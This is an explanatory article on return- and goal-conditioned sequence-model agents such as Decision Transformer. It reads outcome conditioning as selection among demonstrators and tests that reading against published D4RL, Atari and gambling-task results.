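# Return and goal conditioning as selection among demonstrators in sequence-model agents

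## What it means to condition an agent on an outcome

Return conditioning is a way of training an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, on recordings of how others behaved. The model learns to predict the next action in a recording, given an extra input that measures how well the rest of that episode went. At run time the episode has not happened yet, so the user enters the result they want. Goal conditioning works the same way but replaces the number with a place reached in the recording, an image or a written instruction.

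An agent conditioned on an outcome has only learned to predict what somebody did next in episodes that ended that way, though it is natural to think of the outcome as the agent's aim. The recordings often come from several people or programs of unequal skill, and a good result suggests that one of the better ones was playing. Asking for a high score may therefore work largely by making the model imitate the better players in its data, rather than by making it work out how to score.

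*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes language models as learning to simulate many characters from text, and later training as eliciting one of them and refining it into the assistant that users meet. An idea of this kind is simpler to examine in agents trained on recorded behaviour, because researchers often know who produced each recording and can measure how well each demonstrator did.

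### States, actions and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a board position or a camera image. It takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. A policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. A trajectory is the ordered record of one episode's states, actions and rewards. The return is the sum of the episode's rewards, and the return-to-go at a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step onward. If an episode has four steps with rewards of 0, 3, 0 and 7, its return is 10, and its return-to-go at the third step is 7.

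Returns matter more than single rewards because a good action can reduce reward at first. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that provides network coverage and is low on battery. Hovering over a dense cluster of users brings more immediate reward than flying off to recharge, but the mission ends if the battery runs out.

Most reinforcement learning proceeds by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns from a fixed dataset of past trajectories and cannot add to it. This suits settings where experiments are dangerous or expensive. A robot cannot crash thousands of times, as Bista points out, and a hospital cannot try arbitrary treatments. The rule that produced the recorded actions is called the behaviour policy, and it need not come from a single agent. *Learning from the Test* (2026) lists random exploration, hand-written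 rules, expert demonstrations and previously trained agents among its possible sources. Any such source, human or machine, is a demonstrator.

The simplest way to use such data is behaviour cloning, which ignores the rewards. The model learns to give high probability to the action that the demonstrator took in each state. (In symbols, training minimises the sum of −log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs of state s and action a, where π is the model's policy.) Training covers only states that the demonstrators visited, so a small error such as a misaligned grasp can put a robot in a state that its data never covered. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that demonstrations may contain errors and varying operator styles. A perfect clone of a dataset that mixes good and bad play reproduces both in the same proportions. Return conditioning keeps the same training procedure but adds the return to the input,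 which gives good and bad play different labels.

### Two proposals from 2019

Two projects published this idea in December 2019. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed that a network should take the desired reward and a time limit as a command and output actions, whereas standard methods predict reward. Every stretch of past experience is then a correct example of how to obtain exactly the reward it produced, and by Schmidhuber's count a single trial of 1,000 steps gives roughly half a million such examples. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) built working agents on this plan in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, although Barto and Dietterich had earlier written of turning reinforcement learning into supervised learning: "In general, there is no way to do this." In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) arrived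 at a closely related algorithm from the observation that actions with mediocre results are optimal training material for a mediocre policy. In both projects the agent mainly gathered its own data as it learned. In 2021, Decision Transformer applied the approach to fixed datasets, using the kind of network that underlies language models.

Srivastava and colleagues also give a version of the conditioned policy that needs no network. Among all recorded segments that start in state s, last a given number of steps and earn a given total reward, the probability of action a is the fraction that begin with a. A network replaces this table of counts only because most combinations of state and command never occur exactly in the data, and the network can generalise from similar ones. At run time, the agent acts on the current command, receives a reward, subtracts that reward from the target and one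 step from the time limit, and acts again. An agent with a target of 10 that receives a reward of 3 now has a target of 7, which keeps the target consistent with the return-to-go used in training.

### A dataset as a mixture of demonstrators

Suppose now that several demonstrators, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, supplied the data. Let h stand for the history, meaning the states, actions and rewards so far together with the present state. Let a be the next action and R the return-to-go. A model that has learned its data perfectly outputs p(a | h, R), the share of action a among recorded cases with that history and that return-to-go. Some demonstrator took each of those actions, so the probability is a sum over who it was:

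p(a | h, R) = Σₖ p(k, a | h, R)

Each term is the probability of the demonstrator times the probability of the action given the demonstrator, which yields

p(a | h, R) = Σₖ p(k | h, R) · p(a | h, k, R)

Call p(k | h, R) the demonstrator weight. Bayes' rule unpacks it:

p(k | h, R) = p(k | h) · p(R | h, k) / p(R | h)

Given the history alone, each demonstrator k has some probability of having produced it. A few clumsy moves, for example, make a novice more likely. Requesting R multiplies this probability by the rate at which k goes on to reach R from such a position, divided by the average rate across demonstrators. Demonstrators who reach R more often than average therefore gain weight at the expense of the others.

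The remaining factor, p(a | h, k, R), is an outcome filter on one demonstrator's actions:

p(a | h, k, R) = p(a | h, k) · p(R | h, k, a) / p(R | h, k)

For a fixed demonstrator k, the request favours those of k's actions that were more often followed by R. The filter doesn't depend on why R followed, so a move that caused a win gets the same credit as one that merely preceded a stroke of luck. If a demonstrator always does the same thing in a given situation, the filter has no effect there. If the dataset has only one demonstrator, the demonstrator weight is always 1, so the request can act only through the filter.

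Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the same policy without demonstrators. They multiply the behaviour policy's probability of an action by the probability of the requested return after that action, then divide by the overall probability of that return. The two expressions are equal, so we cannot tell from the algebra alone whether a request "really" selects a demonstrator. Cases can differ in how much of the change in behaviour comes from the demonstrator weight and how much from the filter, and in how closely a trained network follows either of them when the request is rare in its data.

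In an early experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained on fixed datasets of a million steps each, all from one partly trained policy, in two simulated tasks. Conditioning on the return did about as well as plain behaviour cloning. Conditioning on the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action does than the behaviour policy's average from the same state, beat the average of the dataset. With only one demonstrator, conditioning could not select among demonstrators, so the result for returns is what one would expect if conditioning on return works mostly through the demonstrator weight. This is weak evidence, though, because a return also reflects every later action in the episode, which makes it a noisy label for any single action, and that noise could explain the result without selection.

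### A skilled demonstrator and a novice

A small example puts numbers on the two factors. A skilled demonstrator reaches a return of 10 in 80% of episodes and a novice does so in 20%. Each supplied half the data. Someone asks for 10. At the start of an episode the weight on the skilled demonstrator becomes

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If the agent draws one demonstrator with these weights and then behaves as that demonstrator normally does, it succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, compared with 0.5 without the condition and 0.8 for the skilled demonstrator alone. Conditioning on success helps, but the agent still does worse than the skilled demonstrator because novices sometimes succeed too, and their successes have the same label in the data.

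How strongly a request favors one demonstrator depends on how much more often that demonstrator reaches the requested outcome than the other does. If the novice reached 10 in only 2% of episodes, the weight on the skilled demonstrator would rise to about 0.98 and the agent's success rate to 78%. If both reached it equally often, the weights would not change. In the original example, asking for a failure puts weight 0.8 on the novice and lowers the success rate to 32%. This works only if the training data include failures. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the best episodes for training and warned that the finished agent might not reliably follow commands for low returns.

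The effect of the outcome filter depends on why the demonstrators fail, which cannot be determined from their success rates. For example, a skilled demonstrator might succeed 80% of the time and a novice 20% in each of two tasks. The first task is a fork where only the correct branch leads to a return of 10, and the demonstrators fail by taking a wrong one. An agent asked for 10 always takes the correct branch and succeeds every time, better than anyone in the data. In the second task, two roads are sometimes closed, with no way to tell in advance. The skilled demonstrator always takes the north road, which is open on 80% of days, and the novice always takes the south road, which is open on 20%. An agent asked for 10 goes north with probability 0.8 and succeeds 68% of the time, although always going north would succeed 80% of the time.

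The 68% figure also assumes that the agent stays with one demonstrator. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) note in *Shaking the foundations* that drawing an action from a mixture is equivalent to first drawing the hidden variable and then drawing an action from the corresponding expert. Whether the next draw falls on the same expert depends on the model's input. A model that receives only the present state has no record of which demonstrator it has been imitating, so it may switch demonstrators mid-episode. If the model receives the whole history, its own earlier actions are part of the evidence about which demonstrator it is imitating, and a few skilled moves make further skilled moves more probable.

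### Imitation with a hidden demonstrator

Imitation learning had made the variable k explicit before anyone conditioned on returns. In *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) assumed that a hidden code, fixed for each episode, picks one policy from a mixture of experts. The demonstrations were not labelled by expert. To stop the model from ignoring the code, the training objective favoured behaviour from which a second network could recover it. In a toy test, three experts each moved around a plane in a characteristic circle. Behaviour cloning drifted off the paths. An earlier method without this incentive produced only one averaged kind of circle, while *InfoGAIL* reproduced all three. The code is designed to select among demonstrators, but it has no built-in connection to quality, so a user has to try its values to find out what each one does.

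*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) used recordings labeled with who made them instead of with rewards. Its model gives each demonstrator a level of expertise in each state, from 0 for nearly random actions to 1 for following the best policy. Training estimates these levels and the best policy together. The method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, which included robot manipulation and chess endgames, by an average of 7% in final reward. The learned policy could outperform even the best demonstrator.

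That last result complicates the idea that conditioning selects a single demonstrator. In the paper's example, one demonstrator is good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming, and an agent that follows whoever is better in each state produces an episode that neither of them did. The mixture formula allows this because the weight on each demonstrator can change with the history. Skill is also hard to separate from style. *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (2026) represents each person as a blend of typical novice and expert behaviours, on the grounds that a less structured model may learn a preferred driving style unrelated to expertise.

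### Four readings of a request

A request for an outcome could act on behaviour in four ways, and they leave different traces.

Under *selection among demonstrators*, conditioning works by changing the weight the agent gives each demonstrator. The agent then adopts the favoured demonstrator's whole manner of playing, including habits that don't affect the return, and these habits stay consistent with one another through an episode. If the skilled demonstrator in the example also keeps close to the left wall, an agent asked for a return of 10 will do so more often. Performance rises with the requested return, then plateaus near that of the best demonstrator. If the data come from a single demonstrator of constant skill, the request has little effect.

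If conditioning works as a *reweighting of actions*, the agent favors actions that more often led to the requested outcome in the data. This effect appears even with data from one demonstrator, because some of that demonstrator's moves turn out better than others. Habits that don't affect the outcome keep their usual frequency. The agent can beat its best demonstrator's average by leaving out mistakes, but if it reproduces the reweighted data exactly, it never takes an action that no demonstrator took in that situation.

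Randomness causes problems for either mechanism, and where it dominates, asking for a high return amounts to selecting lucky outcomes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a case with two actions that the behaviour policy takes equally often. To illustrate, suppose the first action always gives a reward of 0.9, while the second gives 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. Only the second action has ever produced a return of 1, so an agent asked for 1 always chooses it and gets 0.1 on average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as favouring actions with a high upper tail over actions with a high expectation. Schmidhuber recognised the problem in 2019 and suggested training on expected rewards as commands. Alternatively, he suggested giving the network the current time step as well, so that it could learn how the actual reward depended on time and not be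 misled by "a few lucky past experiences".

Ortega and colleagues trace a related error to hidden facts about the task. Suppose a bridge is sound in half the recorded episodes and rotten in the other half, and the demonstrators knew which but the agent cannot tell. High returns come from crossing the sound bridge. The model therefore treats a request for a high return as evidence that the bridge is sound, although the user chose the request and knows nothing about the bridge. If chance or hidden facts affect the return, the agent's results should fall short of the request, and requesting a higher return may make them worse. The gap should disappear in tasks with neither.

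The last possibility is *new behaviour*, which no demonstrator showed. It could come from stitching, where the agent joins good parts of different trajectories into a path that no single trajectory contains. It could also come from roughly following the majority of demonstrators. According to *Transcendence* (2024), a model that reproduces a mixture of experts exactly cannot outperform the best of them, but one that favours the most probable action can if the experts' mistakes differ. Finally, it could come from extrapolation, when the user asks for more than anyone in the data achieved. Schmidhuber suggested commands as high as twice the best reward so far. The mixture formula is undefined for a return that never occurred, because it divides by p(R | h), which is zero, so the network's behaviour there depends on how it generalises. Kumar and colleagues expected this to succeed sometimes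 and fail at other times. Evidence of new behaviour would be a return above the best recorded episode, reached repeatedly in a task where luck cannot explain it. A return above the best demonstrator's average is not enough, because leaving out that demonstrator's mistakes can also produce it.

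## Decision Transformer: asking for a score

Decision Transformer continues a recorded episode much as a language model continues a text. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained small GPT-type networks this way on recordings from Atari games and simulated robots. These networks, called transformers, take in a sequence of vectors called tokens. At each position, the network gathers information from earlier tokens, and learned weights called attention set how much each one counts. Most offline methods estimate how much reward each action will bring and prefer actions with high estimates. Decision Transformer skips that step, so reward enters only through the return in its input.

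### From a target to an action

Each time step supplies three tokens, in the order return-to-go, state, action. With R̂ₜ for the return-to-go at step t, the sequence is

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

The return and the state come before the action because the network needs both to predict what the demonstrator did, and it can use only earlier tokens. Each kind of input has its own layer, which converts it into a vector of 128 numbers. The network then adds the same time-step vector to all three tokens of a step. The input holds only the last K steps. Chen and colleagues set K to 20 for the walking robots, 30 for most Atari games and 50 for Pong.

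During training, the network receives K-step sequences from the dataset and predicts, at each state token, the action that followed. In Atari games, where the agent picks from a short list of moves, the loss is the same as in behaviour cloning. For robots, whose actions are lists of continuous motor commands, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded commands.

The squared loss matters for the question of selection. It is smallest when the network outputs the average recorded action for its input, and with several demonstrators that average is

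E[a | h, R] = Σₖ p(k | h, R) · E[a | h, k, R]

So the robot agent blends the demonstrators' actions in proportion to their weights, rather than drawing one demonstrator and acting as that one would. If two demonstrators have equal weight and one would swing a leg forward while the other would swing it back, the agent holds the leg still, which neither would do. It can behave like one of them only if the request and the history together give that one nearly all the weight.

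The run-time loop is the same one Srivastava and colleagues used, but without the time limit. After each action, the program subtracts the reward from the target, appends the new target and the new state to the sequence, drops anything older than K steps, and runs the network to get the next action.

Chen and colleagues describe the return token in terms close to selection among demonstrators. They write that the user can "specify the expertise of the policy" by choosing the token. They offer this as a way to think about the method, but some of their datasets allow a test of it.

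### One demonstrator, two, or many

The robot data come from D4RL, a public collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning. HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker are simulated robots that run, hop or walk forward. D4RL rescales their scores so that a random policy gets 0 and a reference expert gets 100. For each robot there are three datasets, which differ in who produced them:

- *Medium* holds one million steps from a single, partly trained policy.
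- *Medium-Expert* joins one million steps from that medium policy to one million from an expert.
- *Medium-Replay* holds everything that an agent experienced while it trained up to the medium level, so its demonstrators are successive versions of one learner.

If conditioning works by selecting demonstrators, it should help on Medium-Expert and Medium-Replay and do little on Medium. Testing this requires a good plain cloning baseline, but cloning turned out to be sensitive to its settings. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) retuned the cloning runs and got some very different scores. The table gives both sets of cloning scores, along with those of a small return-conditioned network from *RvS*.

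| Dataset | Robot | Decision Transformer | Plain cloning, original | Plain cloning, retuned | Small network with return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-Expert | HalfCheetah | 86.8 | 59.9 | 55.2 | 92.2 |
| Medium-Expert | Hopper | 107.6 | 79.6 | 52.5 | 101.7 |
| Medium-Expert | Walker | 108.1 | 36.6 | 107.5 | 106.0 |
| Medium | HalfCheetah | 42.6 | 43.1 | 42.6 | 41.6 |
| Medium | Hopper | 67.6 | 63.9 | 52.9 | 60.2 |
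| Medium | Walker | 74.0 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 71.7 |
| Medium-Replay | HalfCheetah | 36.6 | 4.3 | 36.6 | 38.0 |
| Medium-Replay | Hopper | 82.7 | 27.6 | 18.1 | 73.5 |
| Medium-Replay | Walker | 66.6 | 36.9 | 26.0 | 60.6 |

The differences from the original baseline follow the pattern that selection would produce. On Medium-Expert, conditioning added 27 points for HalfCheetah, 28 for Hopper and 72 for Walker. It also added 16 for Reacher, a simulated arm that Chen and colleagues tested separately. On Medium, the differences for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker were −0.5, +3.7 and −3.3 points. On Medium-Replay, the gains for these three tasks ranged from 30 to 55 points.

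Retuning removes two of those gains. On Walker Medium-Expert, where the original gap was widest, the retuned clone scores 107.5 with no return in its input, and on HalfCheetah Medium-Replay it ties with Decision Transformer. The other four mixed datasets still show gains of 32 to 65 points. Oddly, the Walker clone walks like the expert even though half its training data comes from the medium policy. Perhaps the two policies pass through such different postures that the state alone identifies the policy, so a clone that starts out like the expert continues like the expert.

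Reweighting actions could produce much of the same pattern, since a dataset with good and bad demonstrators also contains more good and bad actions to reweight. The Medium datasets help to distinguish this from selection among demonstrators, because each comes from a single policy whose actions still vary in quality. On HalfCheetah and Walker, requesting a return brought no improvement despite that variation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a similar result in a simulation where a shop sets prices for perishable stock. The data come from one near-optimal pricing rule, and Decision Transformer achieves 96.3% of the optimal return, compared with 96.8% for plain cloning.

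Asking for a high return can still help when the data come from a single demonstrator. In Key-to-Door, another of Chen and colleagues' tests, an agent passes through three rooms and earns a reward for reaching the door in the last room, but only if it picked up a key in the first. The data came from random actions, which succeed 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 of these episodes, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time when asked for success, while plain cloning succeeded 1.6% of the time. There was no better demonstrator to select, so the improvement must have come from filtering by outcome. Picking up the key decides the whole return, so the return is a far less noisy label for that action than for one of the hundreds of steps in a Walker episode.

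### Cloning only the best episodes

Chen and colleagues asked whether their model was just imitating a subset of its data. They sorted the data by episode return and trained behavior-cloning models on the top 10%, 25% or 40%, or on all of it. Atari scores in the table below are scaled so that a professional gamer gets 100.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
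| HalfCheetah, Medium | 42.6 | 42.9 | 43.0 | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| Hopper, Medium | 67.6 | 65.9 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 63.9 |
| Walker, Medium | 74.0 | 78.8 | 80.9 | 78.8 | 77.3 |
| Reacher, Medium | 51.2 | 51.0 | 48.9 | 58.2 | 58.4 |
| HalfCheetah, Medium-Replay | 36.6 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 41.1 | 4.3 |
| Hopper, Medium-Replay | 82.7 | 70.6 | 58.6 | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| Walker, Medium-Replay | 66.6 | 70.4 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 36.9 |
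| Reacher, Medium-Replay | 18.0 | 33.1 | 16.2 | 10.7 | 5.4 |
| Breakout (Atari) | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Qbert (Atari) | 15.4 | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Pong (Atari) | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest (Atari) | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

On the robot tasks, some version of filtered cloning beat Decision Transformer in six of the eight datasets, and Decision Transformer won only on Hopper. Cloning the top 10% averaged 56.7. Decision Transformer averaged 54.9 by the scores listed, although the paper prints 56.1. Chen and colleagues point out that the right percentage can only be found by trying each clone in the simulator, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. The target return has the same problem, and Emmons and colleagues, following earlier practice, tuned it for each task.

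This test left out Medium-Expert, the one dataset where the best episodes should come almost entirely from a known demonstrator. Emmons and colleagues report that cloning the top 10% of its episodes gave 92.9 for HalfCheetah, 110.9 for Hopper and 109.0 for Walker, all slightly above Decision Transformer. An agent asked for a high return therefore scores about the same as a clone trained on expert episodes, which supports selection. Medium-Replay is harder to interpret because its top 10% might come from the last and best versions of the learner or from the better episodes of many versions, and filtering by return doesn't distinguish between the two.

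Later work has strengthened the case for the simple filter. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compared it with Decision Transformer on robot manipulation and D4RL tasks where rewards are rare, a setting in which some researchers had claimed Decision Transformer had an advantage. A small network that cloned only the better episodes matched or beat Decision Transformer.

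In Atari, by contrast, discarding data hurt the clones in Breakout, Pong and Seaquest. Decision Transformer beat every clone in those three games, though plain cloning did slightly better in Qbert. Chen and colleagues used 1% of the recordings of one learning agent, or 500,000 steps. The top tenth is only 50,000 steps, from which the network has to learn both to interpret the screen and to play. Decision Transformer can learn to follow the ball from poor episodes and still use the return to tell good play from bad.

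The model therefore does more than imitate a subset of episodes, but this is consistent with selection among demonstrators. Good and bad Breakout players see the same screens and make many of the same moves, so data from one help the network model the other. The network can learn from all the demonstrators, and conditioning then changes how much weight each one gets at run time.

Chen and colleagues shortened the model's context to one timestep (K = 1), so that it saw only the current target and state, though the state included several recent frames. Scores fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout, from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong and from 2.5 to 0.6 on Seaquest, while Qbert barely changed. One of their hypotheses, which comes closer to the idea of a hidden demonstrator, is that a longer history lets the transformer identify which policy produced the actions.

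The Atari clones used the same network and history as Decision Transformer, but without a return. In all four games, the clone outscored a model given a return but no history. If the hypothesis is right, the model learned more on Atari about who was playing from the play itself than from the requested score. But history could help for other reasons, such as showing events that have left the screen, and nobody checked whether the network's internal state identified the demonstrator.

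### A request with two answers

The transformer is not essential on the walking robots. Emmons and colleagues used the small network in the first table, which has two hidden layers of 1,024 units. Its input was the current state and the average reward still to come, with no history. It scored within 10 points of Decision Transformer on all nine datasets and averaged 71.7, compared with 74.7 for Decision Transformer. Most of the benefit on these tasks must therefore come from conditioning on the return, and the current state was the only other input needed.

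Emmons and colleagues then varied the requested score on Walker Medium-Expert. The achieved scores fell only at the levels of the two demonstrators, rather than varying smoothly with the request. A request for 100 gave a score of about 70, and a request for 110 gave about 105. They conclude that the network in effect imitates a subset of the demonstrations without any explicit filter.

The formula for the demonstrator weight may explain why asking for 100 produces 70 even though the data include an expert that scores more than 100. The weight depends on how often each demonstrator gets exactly the requested return, so being able to do better does not help. Suppose the expert's scores follow a bell curve around 108 with a standard deviation of 1, and the medium policy's follow one around 75 with a standard deviation of 12 (both spreads are invented). A score of 100 is eight standard deviations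 below the expert's average but only two above the medium policy's, so nearly all the weight goes to the medium policy. For a requested score of 110, the expert gets about 99% of the weight.

Of the D4RL results, this is the most direct evidence for selection, but it concerns only scores. Gait or posture would better identify which demonstrator the agent was copying, and Emmons and colleagues did not report whether the agent copied those too.

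### How closely the score follows the request

Chen and colleagues varied the target return on Atari and on the Medium-Replay datasets. Achieved returns correlated strongly with requested ones on every task, and they report an almost perfect match for Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. Medium-Replay contains a long series of demonstrators of rising skill, so an agent that selects among them could produce many different scores. Smooth tracking on those datasets is therefore compatible with selection, but reweighting actions would produce the same pattern.

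The Decision Transformer paper also reports that the agent could sometimes exceed the best episode in its data, and gives Seaquest as an example. That would be a sign of new behaviour, but the published numbers do not fit together well. The target for the main Seaquest result was 1,450, described as about five times the best return in the dataset, which puts that best return near 290. Decision Transformer averaged 1,129, and plain cloning, which has no target, averaged 969. Simple imitation is unlikely to have tripled the best score in its data. More likely, the dataset's returns and the game's scores are on different scales, as happens when training data cap each reward at 1. The Qbert numbers have the same problem. Without a common scale, the comparison cannot show that asking for a high score produced new behaviour. Decision Transformer's Seaquest score is also far below a professional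 gamer's 42,055.

In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) measured how closely achieved scores matched requested scores on all nine D4RL datasets. They swept the target across the benchmark's range and computed the root-mean-square gap between the two, which averaged 21 points for Decision Transformer. They describe HalfCheetah agents as almost insensitive to the request, whereas Chen and colleagues reported the opposite.

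A rough calculation helps to interpret these gaps. Suppose the requests are spread evenly from 0 to 100. An agent that ignores them and always scores c then has an error of

√(100²/12 + (50 − c)²)

For HalfCheetah on Medium, c is about 43 and the formula gives an error of 30. The measured error was 29.2, so the agent behaved as if it had no target, as one would expect with a single demonstrator. On HalfCheetah Medium-Replay, ignoring the request would give an error of 32, and following it perfectly up to 37 before levelling off would give 29. The measured error was 30.9, between the two, so it cannot settle the disagreement between the two papers. Most of that error comes from requests that no demonstrator in the data could have met.

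On HalfCheetah Medium-Expert, an agent that switches between the two demonstrators' levels, about 43 and 93, would have an error of at least 19. Decision Transformer's error was 19.8, which is consistent with selection between two policies, although other response curves could give the same number.

Hopper fits less well. With only the medium policy in the data, an agent that ignored the request would have an error of 34. Decision Transformer's error was 16, so it responded to the target even without a second demonstrator to switch to. This is probably because a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so one policy produces both short episodes with low returns and long ones with high returns. A low request can then bring out the behaviour that precedes a fall. HalfCheetah episodes have a fixed length, which leaves less variation in return to select from. Walker can also fall, and on its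 Medium-Expert data the error was 19, about half of what strict switching between scores of 75 and 108 would give. Some of the low requests must have produced scores well below the medium policy's usual level. The two-level result that Emmons and colleagues found with a different network is therefore an incomplete description of return conditioning, even on that dataset.

Part of the mismatch may come from how the network distributes its attention. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) found that most of the attention weight behind each predicted action went to state tokens and little to return tokens. In the paper's tests, the remaining target ended well below zero for every request, meaning the agent collected more reward than the user had asked for. A state usually reveals much about the right action, and often about the demonstrator, so a network trained only to predict actions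 gains little from attending to the return as well.

### Changing how the return enters

*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) redesigns this part of the model, starting from the fact that successive returns-to-go differ by exactly one reward. The series of return tokens therefore contains the latest return plus the past rewards. If the states and actions already show everything relevant about the situation, the past rewards add nothing, and the model needs only the latest return.

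Decoupled DT gives the transformer only states and actions. A single linear layer then uses the latest return to rescale and shift the transformer's output before the model predicts an action. Scores rose on all nine datasets. The gains were under 11 points except on Hopper Medium, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4.

This improvement came mainly from the new way the return reaches the prediction, and removing redundancy explains little of it. When Wang and colleagues kept the original design and hid only the old return tokens, the score on Hopper Medium was just 69.1.

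Selection among demonstrators cannot explain the jump on Hopper, because the data comes from only one. Leaving out the behaviour that leads to falls might be enough to produce it, which would make it a reweighting of the demonstrator's actions. But we can't rule out new behaviour without the best recorded episode for comparison. The jump also suggests that the small gain Chen and colleagues found on Hopper Medium was partly due to a limit of their network, so a flat result on single-demonstrator data is weaker evidence for selection than it first seemed. HalfCheetah on Medium did stay flat under the new design, at 43.0 against 42.5.

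*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, tested whether the return history is redundant elsewhere. The return again stays outside the token sequence, which makes the sequence a third shorter, but the model can combine the return with the states before the transformer processes them. On Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated hand, the average score rose from 32.2 for Decision Transformer to 53.1. The rescaling method that had worked for the walking robots failed here, and the best results came from a version that could use the returns from the whole window. Rewards on Adroit can jump after a tiny change in the state, so past rewards give the model information about events that the states barely show.

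Yang and Zhang also changed the training objective. They trained a critic, a second network that estimates the return an action will lead to, and penalised the model whenever a higher requested return produced an action that the critic rated lower. The average gap between requested and achieved return fell from 21 to 9 points, and on HalfCheetah Medium-Expert it fell from 19.8 to 1.2. The robot's speed rose with the requested return. An error of 1.2 is far too small for an agent that switches between two levels, so this one must have produced a range of scores that neither demonstrator normally gets. On HalfCheetah's Medium data it scored 65.3, compared with about 43 for a clone of the only demonstrator. This looks like new behaviour, though the critic supplied information about action quality that return conditioning alone had not extracted from the same recordings.

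A critic does not guarantee that a model will match the requested return. Yang and Zhang also tested QT, an earlier model that uses a critic to push every action towards the highest estimated value. QT scored well above Decision Transformer when asked for high returns, but its average gap was 34 points because it tended to score high whatever return the user requested.

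## The gambling task: when a high return means luck

The Decision Transformer tests used simulated robots and Atari games, where repeating the same actions leads to almost the same result, so a high return is good evidence of good play. Where chance plays a larger part, a high return can also come from a bad decision and good luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a gambling task with three actions to show that return conditioning can then fail no matter how much data it has.

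### Three actions and one request

The agent acts once and the episode ends. Two of the actions are gambles with even odds.

| Action | Possible rewards | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 5 or −15 | −5 |
| a₁ | 1 or −6 | −2.5 |
| a₂ | always 1 | 1 |

The best choice is a₂. The training data come from a policy that picks each action a third of the time.

Suppose there are 1,200 recorded episodes, about 400 for each action, and the user asks for a return of 1. All 400 safe choices paid 1, but so did about 200 of the a₁ gambles. A third of the episodes with a return of 1 therefore began with a₁, and a model that has learned the data perfectly gambles on a₁ a third of the time. Its expected reward is

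⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 ≈ −0.17

This is still better than the data's average of about −2.17. Other requests do worse. Only a₀ ever yields 5 or −15, so an agent asked for either return always plays a₀ and loses 5 on average. An agent asked for −6 always plays a₁ and loses 2.5 on average, so requesting −6 gives a better average return than requesting 5.

The 200 gambles that paid −6 show that a₁ is a bad choice, but they have a different return label, so they don't affect what the model does when asked for 1. The proportions would be the same with 1.2 million episodes, so more data would only bring the model's estimate closer to one third, which is the wrong answer. Data from a policy that gambled less would help. If the recorded policy had chosen the safe action 90% of the time and each gamble 5% of the time, an agent asked for 1 would gamble in only about 3% of episodes.

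A single random policy produced these recordings, so the whole effect comes from the outcome filter. But the same recordings could have come from three demonstrators, each always playing a different action. Requesting a return of 1 would then put a weight of one third on the demonstrator who always plays a₁. Selection among demonstrators fails here too, because a return of 1 is poor evidence of which demonstrator was playing.

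### Which goals an agent can reliably reach

Paster and colleagues prove a general condition for when such requests work. They describe a goal z as a value of some statistic I(τ), which is anything one can compute from a trajectory τ, such as its return or its final state. A goal is consistently achievable if an agent asked for it always reaches it. (Formally, the expected distance between the requested outcome and the achieved one is zero.) The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that reproduces exactly how often each action followed each history in episodes that reached z. A goal that occurs in the data is then consistently achievable if and only if, at every step t,

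p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, I(τ) = z)

Here p stands for frequencies in the training data. The left side is the chance of the next state given everything so far, and the right side is the same chance given also that the episode ended in z. If the two differ, the goal contains information about how the environment's random events turned out.

A return of 1 fails this test. If we count the result of a gamble as the next state, a₁ loses half the time overall but never in episodes that returned 1. The model therefore learns from a record in which a₁ always wins, which no policy could produce in the environment. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) draws the same distinction for training on successful episodes. Keeping only the successes selects for both good actions and "lucky draws" from the environment, but a policy trained on them can reproduce only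 the actions.

Randomness in the demonstrators' choices is harmless in this respect, because the agent can repeat those choices. In a fully deterministic task, the condition always holds because the history and the action determine the next state.

It also holds, in most cases, for the identity of the demonstrator. Once we know the history h and the action a, learning that demonstrator k took the action tells us nothing more about what happens next:

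p(sₜ₊₁ | h, a, k) = p(sₜ₊₁ | h, a)

So a well-trained agent can meet the request "behave like demonstrator k" even in a game of chance, but it may be unable to meet the request "get a return of 1". The exception is a demonstrator with private knowledge. For example, if only one demonstrator could tell a sound bridge from a rotten one, then who crossed is evidence about the bridge.

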